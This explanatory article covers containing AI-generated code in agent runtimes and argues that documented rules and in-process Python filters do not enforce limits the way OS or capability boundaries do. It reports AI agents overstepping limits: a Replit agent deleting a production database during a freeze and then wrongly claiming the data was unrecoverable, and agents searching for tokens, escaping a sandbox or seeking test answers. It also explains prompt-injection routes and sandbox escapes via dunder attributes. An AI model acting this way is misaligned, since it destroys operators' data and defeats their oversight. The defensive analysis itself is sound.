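# Capabilities versus documented conventions for containing generated code in agent runtimes

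## What happens when an agent runtime executes generated code?

An agent runtime is a program that connects a language model to a computer. It sends the model a task, runs the actions or code that the model produces, and returns the results, usually many times before the task ends. In many runtimes, the model acts by writing short programs in a general-purpose language, most often Python. Generated code is code that a model writes during a task and the runtime runs without a person reading it first.

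Python has functions for reading files, opening network connections and starting other programs, so generated Python code can do much more than its task requires. Some runtimes execute the code inside their own process, where it can do whatever the runtime can do, and limit it only by written instructions about what to leave alone. Other designs enforce limits by putting the code behind an operating-system boundary, or by running it in a language where it can reach only what it has been given through unforgeable references called capabilities.

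### Two ways for a model to act

For example, a company might run a small Python agent runtime that answers questions about internal reports, stored as text files in `/srv/reports`. The runtime gives the model a function, `read_report(name)`, whose documentation has two rules: read only `/srv/reports`, and do not use the network. The runtime's process can also read `/srv/secrets/api.key`, which holds its key for the model provider, and one of its environment variables contains a database password. A user asks which of last year's four quarterly reports mention overdue invoices.

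Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the loop behind structured tool calls. The application sends the model the user's message and a list of tools, each with a name and an input schema. The model replies with a tool name and a JSON object of arguments (JSON is a text format for structured data), here `read_report` and `{"name": "q1.txt"}`. The application extracts the arguments, runs its own function, and sends the output back in the next request. This repeats until the model replies without asking for a tool. Only code that the developers wrote runs. The model chooses among their functions and supplies values, which the developers can check before the function acts on them.

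When the model acts through code, it writes a program that calls the function itself:

```python
for q in ["q1", "q2", "q3", "q4"]:
    if "overdue" in read_report(q + ".txt"):
        print(q)
```

The runtime passes this text to the Python interpreter and adds whatever the program prints to the conversation. If the program fails, the runtime adds the error message instead, and the model can try again. One program replaces four calls, and the reports never enter the conversation.

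This efficiency is the main reason for the format. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang et al., 2024) called it CodeAct and compared it with JSON and plain-text actions on 82 tasks that typically need several tools. Code gave the highest success rate for 12 of the 17 models tested. The best model, a GPT-4 version from late 2023, solved 74.4% of the tasks with code, against 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON, and needed about two fewer turns per task. Those models and percentages are long out of date, but the explanation still applies, which is that a program can loop, branch and keep intermediate results in variables. *Secure code execution*, in Hugging Face's smolagents documentation, makes the same case with the example of an image produced by an earlier action, which is hard to store in a JSON action.

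Later work put whole workflows into a single program. In *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) describe an agent summarising a spreadsheet of several gigabytes. It finds the relevant tools, writes one script to load and filter the data and compute the results, runs the script in a separate environment, and receives only the final figures. Across ten tool servers, they found that this approach used fewer tokens and took less time than calling tools one by one. They also catalogued sixteen classes of attack that the design introduces or makes worse, because decisions that fixed schemas used to constrain are now made in code the model writes.

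Recursive Language Models (RLMs) depend even more heavily on code execution, which they use to process prompts far longer than a model can take in at once (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025). The runtime opens a REPL (a read-eval-print loop, an interpreter session that keeps its variables between inputs), stores the user's prompt there as a variable, and adds a function that calls a model on a smaller piece of text. In each round the model writes code, the REPL runs it, and the runtime appends the code to the model's history with a short summary of the printed output, such as its length and first characters. The loop stops when the code sets a variable named `Final`. *Recursive Language Models* describes the best mechanisms for guardrails as "highly underexplored" in its limitations section.

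A structured tool call can also contain generated code, so the difference between the two formats is not really one of syntax. For example, Anthropic publishes a structured tool for running shell commands. A request to that tool is JSON, but its argument is a program, so a runtime that carries out the request is executing generated code.

### What the code inherits from its process

An operating system runs each program as a process. A process runs under a user account and has its own memory, which other processes cannot ordinarily read. It also has open files, connections, and environment variables, which are named text values that it receives when it starts. Administrators often put passwords and keys in these variables. To open a file or a connection, code makes a system call, which the operating system allows or refuses according to the permissions of the process. Those permissions are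 the same whether a developer or a model wrote the code.

The simplest way to run generated code in Python is the built-in function `exec()`. It takes a string and runs it as Python, whatever it contains, and Real Python, a tutorial site, advises "extreme care and caution" when the string comes from an untrusted source. `exec()` does not start a new process. Code that runs this way therefore has the full process authority of the runtime, which includes:

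- every file that the runtime's account may read, change or delete, often including the runtime's own configuration;
- the network, including internal services that outsiders cannot reach;
- the environment variables, with any passwords in them;
- the runtime's memory, where there may be a logged-in client for the model provider or, in a runtime with several users, other people's conversations;
- files and database connections that the runtime has already opened;
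- the right to start child processes, which ordinarily run under the same account and receive a copy of the environment;
- processor time and memory, so that an endless loop can stall the runtime and a crash can end it.

The core of the report reader could look like this:

```python
import contextlib, io
from pathlib import Path

def read_report(name):
    """Return the text of a report.

    Read only files in /srv/reports. Do not use the network.
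    """
    if Path(name).name != name:
        raise ValueError("not a report name")
    return (Path("/srv/reports") / name).read_text()

def run(generated_code):
    out = io.StringIO()
    with contextlib.redirect_stdout(out):
        exec(generated_code, {"read_report": read_report})
    return out.getvalue()
```

The developers have taken some care here. `read_report` rejects any name that contains a path, so a request for `../secrets/api.key` raises an error. Now suppose the model writes a different program:

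```python
print(open("/srv/secrets/api.key").read())
```

The program prints the key. `open` is one of Python's built-in functions, and `exec()` makes the built-ins available unless the caller supplies a different set. `open` makes a system call, and the operating system checks whether the runtime's account has permission to read the file. It does, because the runtime needs the key, so the call succeeds. The check on names is inside `read_report`, which never runs. Another one-line program can get the database password by looking it up in `os.environ`. Both programs use ordinary functions as intended, so neither needs an exploit.

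The runtime then adds the output to the conversation, as it does with any other output, and sends it to the model provider with the next request. Returning only the first characters of the output, as an RLM does, would do little to protect keys, because they are short.

### The environments of the RLM library

The report reader is an invented example, but real software runs code the same way. The RLM paper's official Python library does so in its default environment, LocalREPL. According to RLM's *LocalREPL* documentation, this environment runs generated code with `exec()` in the same process as the host application, shares that process's memory and installed packages, and provides no network isolation. LocalREPL blocks a few built-in functions, including `eval`, but allows `open`, so the line that reads the key file would also work there, on any file the host process has permission to read.

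The library supports six other environments, which differ mostly in how separate the code is from the host. IPython, an interactive Python shell, can run the code in the host process or in a separate one. According to the RLM README, the separate process lets the runtime enforce a hard time limit and keeps the code's variables apart from the host's. But a child process normally runs under the same user account as its parent, so a separate process alone would not stop the code from reading `/srv/secrets/api.key`.

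With Docker, the code runs in a container on the same machine. The container has its own filesystem, network namespace and process tree, as RLM's *DockerREPL* page describes, and it reaches the model through a small proxy on the host. The path `/srv/secrets` would not exist inside the container unless someone mounted it. RLM's *REPL Environments* page lists Docker as "non-isolated" because the container shares a machine with the runtime, while the README calls the container "fully isolated from the host". The maintainers may be using "isolated" in two senses, but a developer choosing by the label alone could be misled.

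Modal, a cloud provider, offers stronger separation by running the code on a remote machine that has its own files and network and cannot connect to the host directly. RLM's *ModalREPL* page describes how the code can still query a model. A small server inside the sandbox queues the requests, and the host polls that queue every tenth of a second, forwards any requests and posts the replies. RLM also supports sandboxes from Prime Intellect, Daytona and E2B.

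Isolation makes custom tools harder to supply and slows execution. The tools have to enter the isolated environment as source text or plain data, because a live Python function in the host cannot be passed to another process. The report reader could not pass `read_report` directly, as it does now. Network round trips add delay, and the authors note slow running times with Prime Intellect's sandboxes in particular.

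The documentation for RLM 0.1.3, released in June 2026, describes the default as "pretty reasonable for some local low-risk tasks, like simple benchmarking". It warns that the default can cause problems where malicious users can influence the prompts or tool calls, and that nobody should use it in production. For untrusted generated code or sensitive data, it recommends the cloud sandboxes. The default seems reasonable for someone running a benchmark on a machine with nothing worth stealing, but it is a poor fit for the report reader, because that runtime holds two secrets and reads documents that other people wrote.

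*EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents built on small models, also passes generated code to `exec()` with a filtered set of names, and recommends a Docker sandbox for production. In mid-2025 the smolagents library also ran code locally by default, but in an interpreter that Hugging Face had written for the purpose. It offered remote execution to users who wanted to be "extra cautious".

### Why treat generated code as untrusted

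Generated code can do damage without hostile intent, and any hostile intent behind it may come from someone other than the user. This is true even when a developer might reasonably consider the code safe because they picked the model, the user asked an honest question, and the program is an attempt to answer it.

A model's dangerous mistakes are programs that run but act on the wrong thing. Syntax errors are harmless because the interpreter rejects the program. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which explains how the company screens its programming agent's actions, includes a case from an internal incident log. A user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent searched the jobs on a shared cluster, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it. In the report reader, the equivalent would be a program that is meant to delete its temporary files but has the wrong directory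 in a variable.

Anthropic separately lists overeager behaviour, in which the model understands the task but pursues it further than the user would approve. One agent in the log met an authentication error partway through its work and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal compute cluster. The report reader could easily behave the same way if a report refers to figures in the database, the model has no tool for the database, and there is a password in the environment.

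The log is evidence that such things happen, but it does not measure how often. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports figures for sessions from May and June 2026, graded by the severity of the harm and by how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Anthropic drew these from sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, so the figures cannot give a rate for ordinary use either.

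Prompt injection is text that reaches the model and steers it towards actions the user did not want. In the indirect form, as Felendler and colleagues define it, the attacker never talks to the model, but plants instructions in a document, web page or tool output that the model will later read. Anyone who can place a file in `/srv/reports` can include instructions for the model, and if the model follows them, the next program it writes will do what that person wants. Error messages are another route, because runtimes commonly return them to the model word for word to use in its next attempt.

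*Hidden in the Comments* (2026) measured how readily planted text changes the code that models write. Ten open-weight models produced completions with security weaknesses of medium or higher severity in 77% to 92% of cases when the surrounding code contained insecure instructions, and in 2% to 5% of cases when it did not. Instruction-tuned models followed the planted instructions about as often as models without that tuning. The experiment counted flaws in the code, not attempts to steal a key, and it leaves closed models and those with heavy safety training to future work. It is good evidence that text in the context can control what a program contains, but it doesn't show how often a current commercial agent would comply.

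Anthropic adds another possible cause, a misaligned model that pursues its own goal, but wrote that it did not see this in practice at the time. A runtime does not need to identify which of these causes is behind a program, because blocking the harmful action is the right response to all of them. Felendler and colleagues use a similar threat model. They assume that an adversary controls the user's input, the tool outputs and the error messages, and they trust the execution environment only if its isolation and runtime controls work.

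## Why does a documented rule not constrain the code?

The report reader's two access rules are in the docstring of `read_report`, the explanatory text inside the function. The runtime can copy this text into the prompt, and a model that reads it will often follow the rules when it writes its program. But Python does not check the program against any docstring when `exec()` runs it, so the rules do not limit what the program can do.

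Rules like these are conventions documented for a model or a programmer, and no mechanism checks that the code follows them. Enforcing them requires a mechanism outside the code's control that makes a forbidden access fail.

### Kinds of convention

Many conventions in agent runtimes are instructions to the model. Developers put them in system prompts (standing instructions that come before the conversation), in tool descriptions such as docstrings, and in instruction files, often named `AGENTS.md`, that a coding agent reads when it starts work on a project. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 public repositories with such files. The file for Microsoft's VS Code editor forbids the command `npm run compile` because the project compiles its code another way.

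Programmers also have conventions among themselves, which are much older than language models. In Python, a leading underscore, as in `_client`, marks a name as private to its module, and many projects have modules with "internal" in their names. The interpreter still lets any code use these names and modules. VS Code's file has a similar rule that one component must not change another by writing to its storage keys. Such rules work fairly well among colleagues because a reviewer will probably object when someone breaks one, but generated code runs before anyone reviews it.

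Declared permissions look most like enforcement. Suppose the developers of the report reader add a configuration file:

```json
{"tool": "read_report", "read": ["/srv/reports"], "network": false}
```

The permissions in this JSON file are enforced only if some component checks the file on every file access and connection, and refuses any that the file does not allow. If the runtime only displays the file on a settings page or copies it into the prompt, the file is documentation. The JSON looks the same either way, so a developer has to find the code that makes a forbidden access fail to know whether the permissions are enforced.

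### The reference monitor test

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) addressed a similar problem for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. A user who could write programs might use one to alter the operating system and turn off its security controls. Designers of commercial systems had dismissed this threat as unrealistic, so their controls could contain accidents and errors but not a deliberate attack. An agent runtime that executes generated code faces much the same problem, because the agent whose access must be limited also chooses which programs to run.

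The study is the usual source for the concept of a reference monitor, a component that decides whether each access may go ahead. It has to meet three requirements:

- it checks every access, with no way around it;
- the code that it checks cannot alter it or its rules;
- it is small and simple enough for people to verify that it works.

Instructions to the model meet none of these requirements. An instruction may influence the program the model writes, but nothing checks the program against the instruction when it opens a file. Anyone who can place text in the model's context can undermine the instruction, for example by planting a report in `/srv/reports`. A neural network with billions of parameters interprets the instruction, and nobody can verify its behavior for all inputs.

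Conventions among programmers fail because no component checks them. A declared permission that nothing reads fails for the same reason, however short and clear the file is. Even if the developers add a check, it may run inside the runtime's process, where generated code shares memory with it and could change the check or the list of permissions. Filters inside the interpreter have the same problem.

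The report reader does have two real checks. One is in `read_report`, which rejects any name that contains a path. A developer can verify it at a glance, but a program that calls `open` never goes through it. The other is the operating system's permission check, which is far stronger. The kernel, the core of the operating system, checks every attempt to open a file, whichever function made it, and an ordinary process cannot alter the kernel. (Modern kernels have millions of lines of code, so they do poorly on the requirement of being small.)

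The operating system enforces a different rule from the one in the docstring. The docstring forbids reading the key file, but the runtime's account has permission to read it, and the operating system checks only that permission. Stronger wording in the docstring would not change this. The developers would have to change what the process is allowed to do or run the code somewhere else.

### Asking the model to comply

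In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit broke written rules and deleted a live database. It belonged to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs, who was trying out the agent. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) reports that he had told it not to change any code without permission. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) quotes another instruction, to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The deletion happened during what Lemkin called a code and action freeze. According to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025), the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he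 recovered it by hand.

Most of this account comes from Lemkin's own posts, though Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The agent produced messages saying it had "panicked", but these are weak evidence about the cause, especially since its statement about recovery was wrong. The cause matters less than the agent's access. The agent was working on development but could delete production data, and no mechanism enforced the freeze. Masad announced an automatic separation of development and production databases, which addresses the access directly. He also promised better rollback and a mode that limits the agent to planning and chat.

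*From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) uses the deletion as an example of a rule paired with the wrong kind of enforcement. The paper separates how precisely a policy is defined from how reliably a mechanism enforces it. A strict policy, such as a rule about which accounts may delete records, is precise enough to write in a formal language. A fuzzy policy, such as a rule against flattering the user, needs judgement to apply. Hard enforcement is deterministic and often comes with guarantees, while soft enforcement relies on a machine learning model and works only with some probability.

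Soft enforcement is reasonable for a fuzzy policy, such as a ban on flattery, because no deterministic mechanism can recognise a violation. Baracaldo objects to its use for strict policies that developers could enforce with a hard mechanism, such as a program that blocks a list of forbidden words. She calls writing these policies into a prompt "Pretty Please" enforcement and suggests that people do it because it is so easy. Any policy that can be worded can go into a prompt, which gives the impression that something is enforcing it.

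By this standard, neither of the report reader's rules belongs in the prompt. Whether a file is inside `/srv/reports` and whether a program opened a network connection both have exact answers. An instruction to leave out personal details irrelevant to the user's question would be fuzzy, so the prompt would be a sensible place for it.

Developers can also train a model to follow its instructions more reliably. Baracaldo recommends this, but counts the trained model as only one layer of defence, because no known method makes a model follow its instructions every time. A second model used as a guard has similar weaknesses. She cites an attack called FragFuse, which stores pieces of a forbidden instruction across an agent's long-term memory. It defeated four agents whose access rules were in their prompts, and three systems that use models to check an agent's actions.

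### How often models break written rules

Sharma measured how well a coding agent follows an instruction file by giving it 300 bug-fixing tasks from twelve Python projects. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and had the project's `AGENTS.md` in its context. With nothing enforcing the file, 99 of the 300 patches broke at least one of its rules.

The tasks were older than instruction files, so Sharma had a model write the files from each project's contributor guides and configuration. Another automated step turned the rules into 788 checks, which were used to identify violations. People reviewed a sample of 384 violations that the checks had found in existing code and agreed with about 83% of them, so the true number of faulty patches could be somewhat lower than 99. Most of the rules concerned style, tools and code structure, and a model may follow a rule about passwords more reliably.

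ContextCov, Sharma's system, runs the same checks while the agent works and returns any violation as an error message, for up to five rounds. This cut the number of faulty patches to 35. Some of that drop is to be expected, because the agent was correcting its work against the checks that later scored it. But the agent also fixed more of the bugs, 172 against 159, according to a separate test suite. Sharma also tried a second model as a reviewer and reports that only 151 patches then followed all the rules, fewer than with no reviewer. However, the paper gives exactly the same count and average for the reviewer's own verdicts on those patches, so one set of figures may be a copying error.

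Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, studied agents that act through structured tool calls. They used τ²-bench, a simulated customer service benchmark in which the agent's system prompt contains a company's written policy and its tools can change bookings or orders. They ran the 50 airline tasks five times each with gemma-4-26B, a fairly small open-weight model. The agent made 353 calls that changed stored data, and 234 of them (66.3%) broke at least one of 16 policy clauses that the researchers had written as checkable rules.

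The 66.3% figure is a share of state-changing calls, not of conversations, and it excludes lookups. It depends heavily on one clause, which requires the customer's explicit confirmation before a change. The checker requires a new confirmation for each change. If one "yes" can cover several changes that the agent announced together, the rate falls to 36.8%. When a stronger model reviewed a sample of the checker's decisions, its verdicts differed on about half, partly over this clause and partly because of the stronger model's own factual errors. The range from 36.8% to 66.3% is more informative than either figure alone.

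NOMOS is a gate between the agent and its tools. It turns the written policy into rules in advance, and ordinary code then checks each proposed call against them. The gate accepts facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so if the model falsely claims that the user has agreed, the claim has no effect. The table compares agents that only had the rules in their context with agents that also had checks outside the model.

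| Test | What the figures count | Rules in context only | With outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, bug fixes (Sharma) | patches that break a rule | 99 of 300 (33.0%) | 35 of 300 (11.7%) |
| gemma-4-26B, airline (Yu and colleagues) | changes that break a clause | 234 of 353 (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B, airline (Yu and colleagues) | changes that break a clause | 359 of 413 (86.9%) | 2 of 28 (7.1%) |
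| gemma-4-26B, retail (Yu and colleagues) | changes that break a clause | 188 of 611 (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) |

The airline agents made far fewer changes with the gate in place because it blocked hundreds of attempts. They still completed more tasks because many of the blocked changes would have made the task fail. In the retail tests, the number of changes and the success rate stayed about the same.

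Another of their experiments separates what a model tries to do from what it manages to do, using banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. Without a defence, 46.5% of the attacks on gemma succeeded. Repeating the user's request in the prompt, a soft measure, reduced this to 31.9%. With the gate, the model was still almost as easy to mislead, and the agent tried to make the attacker's call in 42.4% of cases, but the gate blocked every one and no attack succeeded.

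Neither NOMOS nor ContextCov would contain the report reader's generated code. The NOMOS gate checks tool calls, but a Python program can open a file without making one. ContextCov intercepts certain shell commands and inspects source code, but Sharma describes it as protection against a well-meaning agent's mistakes, not as a security sandbox.

The agents that Yu and colleagues tested were also much weaker than the best commercial models. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, gives figures for a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7. On a public benchmark for prompt injection, attacks on it succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5% to 6% of the time when the attacker could adapt and try 100 times. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier that screens actions in its coding agent missed about 17% of overeager actions and blocked about 0.4% of harmless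 commands. These are good results for soft defences, but a runtime that holds a database password may run thousands of programs, and an attacker can often try again.

### What conventions are good for

Documented rules are still worth writing. They take a few lines of text, need no extra infrastructure, and usually work with a cooperative model. In Sharma's test, two thirds of the patches followed every rule although nothing enforced the rules. Documentation also helps when a mechanism enforces the rule, because a model told that the network is closed will not waste a turn on a program that needs it. Baracaldo accepts using a prompt to guide a model's plans, as long as nobody mistakes the prompt for enforcement.

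Access checks also cannot enforce some norms. Whether a change to VS Code misuses another component's storage keys depends on who owns the keys and what the change is for. ContextCov has a model judge this and issues a warning instead of blocking the change. The airline policy requires the agent to list the details of a change before asking for a "yes", and Yu and colleagues left this requirement out of their checker because a machine could not check it. In one of their travel tests, a planted instruction led the agent to email the user's passport and card numbers to an address that the user had named for another purpose. The gate allowed the email because its rule checked the recipient, which was acceptable.

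Strict enforcement can also make an agent less useful. On AgentDojo's tasks for the workplace chat service Slack, the gate stopped every attack on gemma but cut the success rate on ordinary tasks from 90.5% to 14.3%. Its rules blocked messages to people and channels that the user had not named, and many legitimate tasks required the agent to find those names by reading. A gate this strict would probably be unusable for a company whose agents do that kind of work. On the banking tasks, the same approach lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points.

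Enforcement also often starts from written policies. ContextCov and NOMOS both generate their checks from documents, but the translation is difficult. A model turned a clause about authenticating the customer before any action into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication was complete, including the two tools that perform it. An employee would not read the clause that way, but a mechanism applies a rule as written. NOMOS had to repair or reject 37% of the candidate rules for the airline because of structural faults.

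### Would better models make enforcement unnecessary?

A developer might reasonably expect documented rules to become enough if models keep getting better at following instructions, and the evidence partly supports this. The highest violation rates above come from small or older models, and Yu and colleagues mention one model that refused most injected instructions before they reached the gate. Anthropic reports that its models have improved on most of its behaviour tests. For a runtime with no secrets and nothing important to delete, a good model with clear instructions may already be adequate.

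Some failures have little to do with a model's ability. In February 2026, as an internal exercise, a researcher at Anthropic persuaded an employee to start the company's coding agent with a prompt that looked like a routine task. The setup steps included reading the employee's cloud credentials and sending them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the user, whose wishes the model is supposed to follow, the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic believes a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same thing. A more careful model might become suspicious, but blocking the outgoing connection would have stopped the credentials from being sent without anyone having to judge the request.

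Anthropic has found that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, including ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Its models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task and searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. Anthropic gives no rates for these examples, so they don't show whether such behaviour is becoming more or less common overall. They do show that a model that makes fewer errors may still exceed its authorised limits, so a developer should not infer one from the other.

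The more often a model has to follow a rule, the more likely it also is to break it at least once. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-as-Code* that a model follows a rule in its prompt only with some probability, and that a stronger model lowers the chance of error at each step without removing it. If a model has *n* independent opportunities to break a rule and complies each time with probability *p*, the chance that it never breaks the rule is *p*ⁿ. With *p* = 0.999 and *n* = 1,000, this is about 37%. A model with a tenth of the error rate would raise it to about 90%, but giving that model ten times as much work would lower it to 37% again. Real errors are not independent, so this is only an illustration. Still, companies tend to give better models longer tasks and wider access, which increases both the number of opportunities to break a rule and the damage from a single failure.

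Finally, an operator needs a way to know that a model is good enough. Testing can reveal violations, but it cannot easily establish that none remain. Anderson argued that when a team tried and failed to break into the Air Force's computers, the only safe conclusion was that the system's security was unknown. With a language model, the operator also has to repeat the tests whenever the model changes. The NOMOS rules for the airline did not need to change when Yu and colleagues replaced gemma with Llama, even though Llama broke the policy more often when nothing stopped it.

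## Can restrictions inside the same interpreter hold?

Developers who want more than a written rule but don't want to start a second process can try to restrict generated code inside the interpreter that runs it. The runtime might remove dangerous functions, reject some programs before they start, or check operations as they happen. These filters enforce their restrictions by raising errors. They catch many accidents, but code written to get around them has often succeeded. The maintainers of Python, Node.js and Java have each warned against relying on such filters or withdrawn their own.

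### What each filter intercepts

Python looks up names such as `open` and `print` in a table of built-in functions. `exec()` lets the caller supply a different table, so the developers of the report reader could replace the call in `run` with this:

```python
allowed = {"print": print, "len": len, "range": range, "sorted": sorted}
exec(generated_code, {"__builtins__": allowed, "read_report": read_report})
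```

The program that printed the key would now fail, because the name `open` is missing from the table. Import statements would also fail, because Python finds its import function in the same table. But a reduced set of built-ins blocks only access by name, and Python code can also reach a function through another object that refers to it.

Many useful programs need imports, so developers often put the import function back with an allowlist, a list of the modules it may load. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes DrugClaw, an agent that answers questions about medicines by writing short programs against drug databases. These programs may import only `json`, `math`, `re` and `statistics`. An allowlist is safe only if the listed modules, and any modules they load, are harmless. That condition plausibly holds for `math`, but it fails for a spreadsheet library, which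 has to open files and so gives file access to any program that may import it.

A runtime can also inspect a program before running it. Python's `ast` module turns source text into a syntax tree, which represents each statement and expression as a node, and a checker can reject any tree with a forbidden node. DrugClaw's checker rejects nine kinds of node, including `while` loops, class definitions and `lambda` expressions. *SeqMaestro* (Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar check in a system for finding patterns in DNA and RNA, where a model writes small Python functions that compute properties of a sequence. The checker rejects attribute names that begin with a double underscore, which Python uses for its internals, and any reference to `open`, `eval`, `exec`, `compile` or `getattr`. It allows only imports and function definitions at the top level of the file.

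Inspecting a program's text can miss what it will do, because a program can assemble a name while it runs and then look it up, and the syntax tree contains only the pieces. The most obvious way to do this is with `getattr`, which finds an attribute from a string, and that is presumably why SeqMaestro bans it. The checker and the interpreter must also read the program the same way. SeqMaestro compiles the tree it inspected instead of parsing the text again, so the program that runs is the one that passed the check.

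A purpose-built evaluator walks through the program's syntax tree and carries out each operation itself instead of passing the program to Python's own interpreter. It can therefore check every addition, function call and attribute lookup. The local executor in Hugging Face's smolagents library works this way. Containment depends on the evaluator's developers handling every operation correctly and exposing only safe functions. When generated code calls one of those functions, the ordinary interpreter runs the function's body, and the evaluator has no control over what happens there.

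*PEP 578* (Dower, 2018) proposed building audit hooks into Python 3.8. A hook is a function that the interpreter calls when it performs certain operations, such as opening a file, importing a module, compiling code or connecting to a network address. It receives the event's name and arguments, and can stop the operation by raising an exception. A hook that refused every path outside `/srv/reports` would stop a program from opening the key file, however the program obtained `open`. The hook would also apply to the runtime's own code, so it would have to determine which code had made each call. Hooks can contain generated code only if every dangerous operation raises an event and the code cannot tamper with the hooks.

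Policy libraries work at a higher level, comparing each tool call with a policy before the tool runs. In *AgentKernel*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) criticise these libraries because the policy engine and the agent share one process. Their main example is Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which they quote as offering "application-level governance, not OS kernel-level isolation". They also object that a hook may inspect a tool's parameters but cannot control the system calls that the tool then makes, so a child process started inside a tool can exceed what the policy allowed. Zou and colleagues have a reason to stress these weaknesses because they are proposing an operating-system layer, but Microsoft's description supports their point about isolation.

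Sharing a process matters less when a model acts only through structured tool calls, because no code from the model runs there and the model cannot alter the policy engine. Zou and colleagues also point out that an operating system cannot detect a prompt injection in a tool's output, because the text is well-formed data and breaks no system-call rule. A library that inspects tool calls and their contents may detect it. But once the process also runs generated code, a policy library has the same gap as the NOMOS gate, because a program can act without making a tool call.

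### Why the filters fail against a determined program

Python is a reflective language, so a running program can examine, and often change, its own objects, classes and functions. Debuggers, test tools and web frameworks depend on this. A program can also usually reach many other objects from one object. It can find a value's class and related classes. A function keeps a reference to the variables of its module because it needs them when it runs.

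The developers of the report reader want generated code only to call `read_report`, but they pass `exec()` a reference to the whole function object. Chains of references connect this object to everything else on the runtime's heap (the area of memory where the interpreter keeps its objects), including the client that holds the key for the model provider. Leaving `open` out of the table of built-ins removes one reference to it, but `open` stays in memory because the runtime needs it to read reports.

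Dower describes this conflict as the fundamental reason every past attempt to sandbox CPython, the standard Python interpreter, has failed. A sandbox has to deny generated code some functions that Python needs to run normally. For example, removing the ability to compile text into code would also stop Python from importing modules from source files. If that ability remains in any form, a program has too many indirect ways to reach it. Dower adds that nobody has found a feasible general method for deciding whether a given operation is safe.

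Wang and colleagues recognise the same danger in DrugClaw, where even a program that passes their checks could in principle use the database object it receives to reach the host process. DrugClaw therefore gives the program a proxy that passes on ordinary requests but refuses access to the attributes that reveal an object's internals. This closes a well-known group of routes, as SeqMaestro's ban on double underscores does. The proxy works only if the program never gets a reference to an unprotected object some other way, such as through a return value or an error.

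Generated code may also be able to change the filter's own state. In a Python runtime, an allowlist or a table of permitted functions is usually an ordinary Python object, and generated code that gets a reference to it can change it. Audit hooks have some protection because Python has no function for removing or replacing them. Even so, Python's *Clarify in docs that sys.addaudithook is not for sandboxes* (2022) added a warning that malicious code can "trivially disable or bypass" hooks installed from Python code. The hooks are in the process's memory, and some Python modules can write to that memory directly.

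In-process filters therefore fail two of Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor, because a program can bypass or alter them. They also do poorly on the third, simplicity. Even if the syntax check is only fifty lines long, the developer has to establish that no chain of references leads from any permitted object to a forbidden one. That depends on the interpreter and every module in the process, and it can change whenever someone updates them. Languages designed for capability safety leave out such routes, whereas in-process filters have to block them one by one in a language whose own libraries use them.

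### LocalREPL and smolagents

LocalREPL, the default environment of the RLM library, blocks a few functions but leaves the main risks in place. According to RLM's documentation, it blocks `eval`, `exec`, `compile`, `input`, `globals` and `locals`. Blocking `eval`, `exec` and `compile`, which turn text into running code, makes little difference because the model can write the same code directly into its program. Blocking `input` is sensible because it prevents a program from waiting for somebody to type. Generated code can still call `open` and use the network. The developers could not simply cut the process off from all connections, because `llm_query()`, the function that generated code uses to query a model, sends its requests over TCP, a standard network protocol.

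The documentation calls this arrangement a "sandboxed namespace", which could mislead a hurried reader, because the list only changes which names a program can use.

Hugging Face put far more work into the local executor of smolagents. According to an early version of its tutorial on secure execution, the executor loaded only the modules that the user had listed, limited the number of operations to stop infinite loops, and refused any operation that its developers had not defined in advance. This allowlist of language operations is a much stronger starting point than LocalREPL's list of forbidden names.

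Even so, Hugging Face called this solution "not watertight". In its example, a model tuned to do harm has permission to use Pillow, an image library, and fills the hard drive by saving thousands of images. The user has allowed each step of such a program. Hugging Face considered this unlikely for users who chose their own model and reported that it had never observed any damage, but it did not mention prompt injection.

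Two more direct escapes later received CVE numbers, which identify publicly known software vulnerabilities:

- CVE-2025-5120 affected version 1.14.0, and version 1.17.0 fixed it. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail*, an entry of July 2025 in the US National Vulnerability Database, attackers could use modules and functions on the allowlist to run arbitrary code on the host.
- CVE-2025-9959 affected all versions before 1.21.0. JFrog's *Sandbox escape in smolagents Local Python execution environment via dunder attributes* (2025) attributes it to incomplete checks on attributes with double underscores ("dunder" is short for this).

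Each flaw broke an assumption behind the evaluator. In one, the permitted functions could do more than the developers intended, and in the other, the evaluator handled one type of access only partly. Version 1.17.0 fixed the earlier flaw but still had the later one, so an operator who updated promptly after the first report remained exposed.

JFrog gave CVE-2025-9959 a severity score of 7.6 out of 10 and noted that an attacker needs a prompt injection to make the agent write malicious code. That condition is easy to meet when the agent reads other people's documents, as the report reader does. An assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, added to the record on the day of publication, listed no known exploitation, so the record is evidence of a weakness but not of harm to users.

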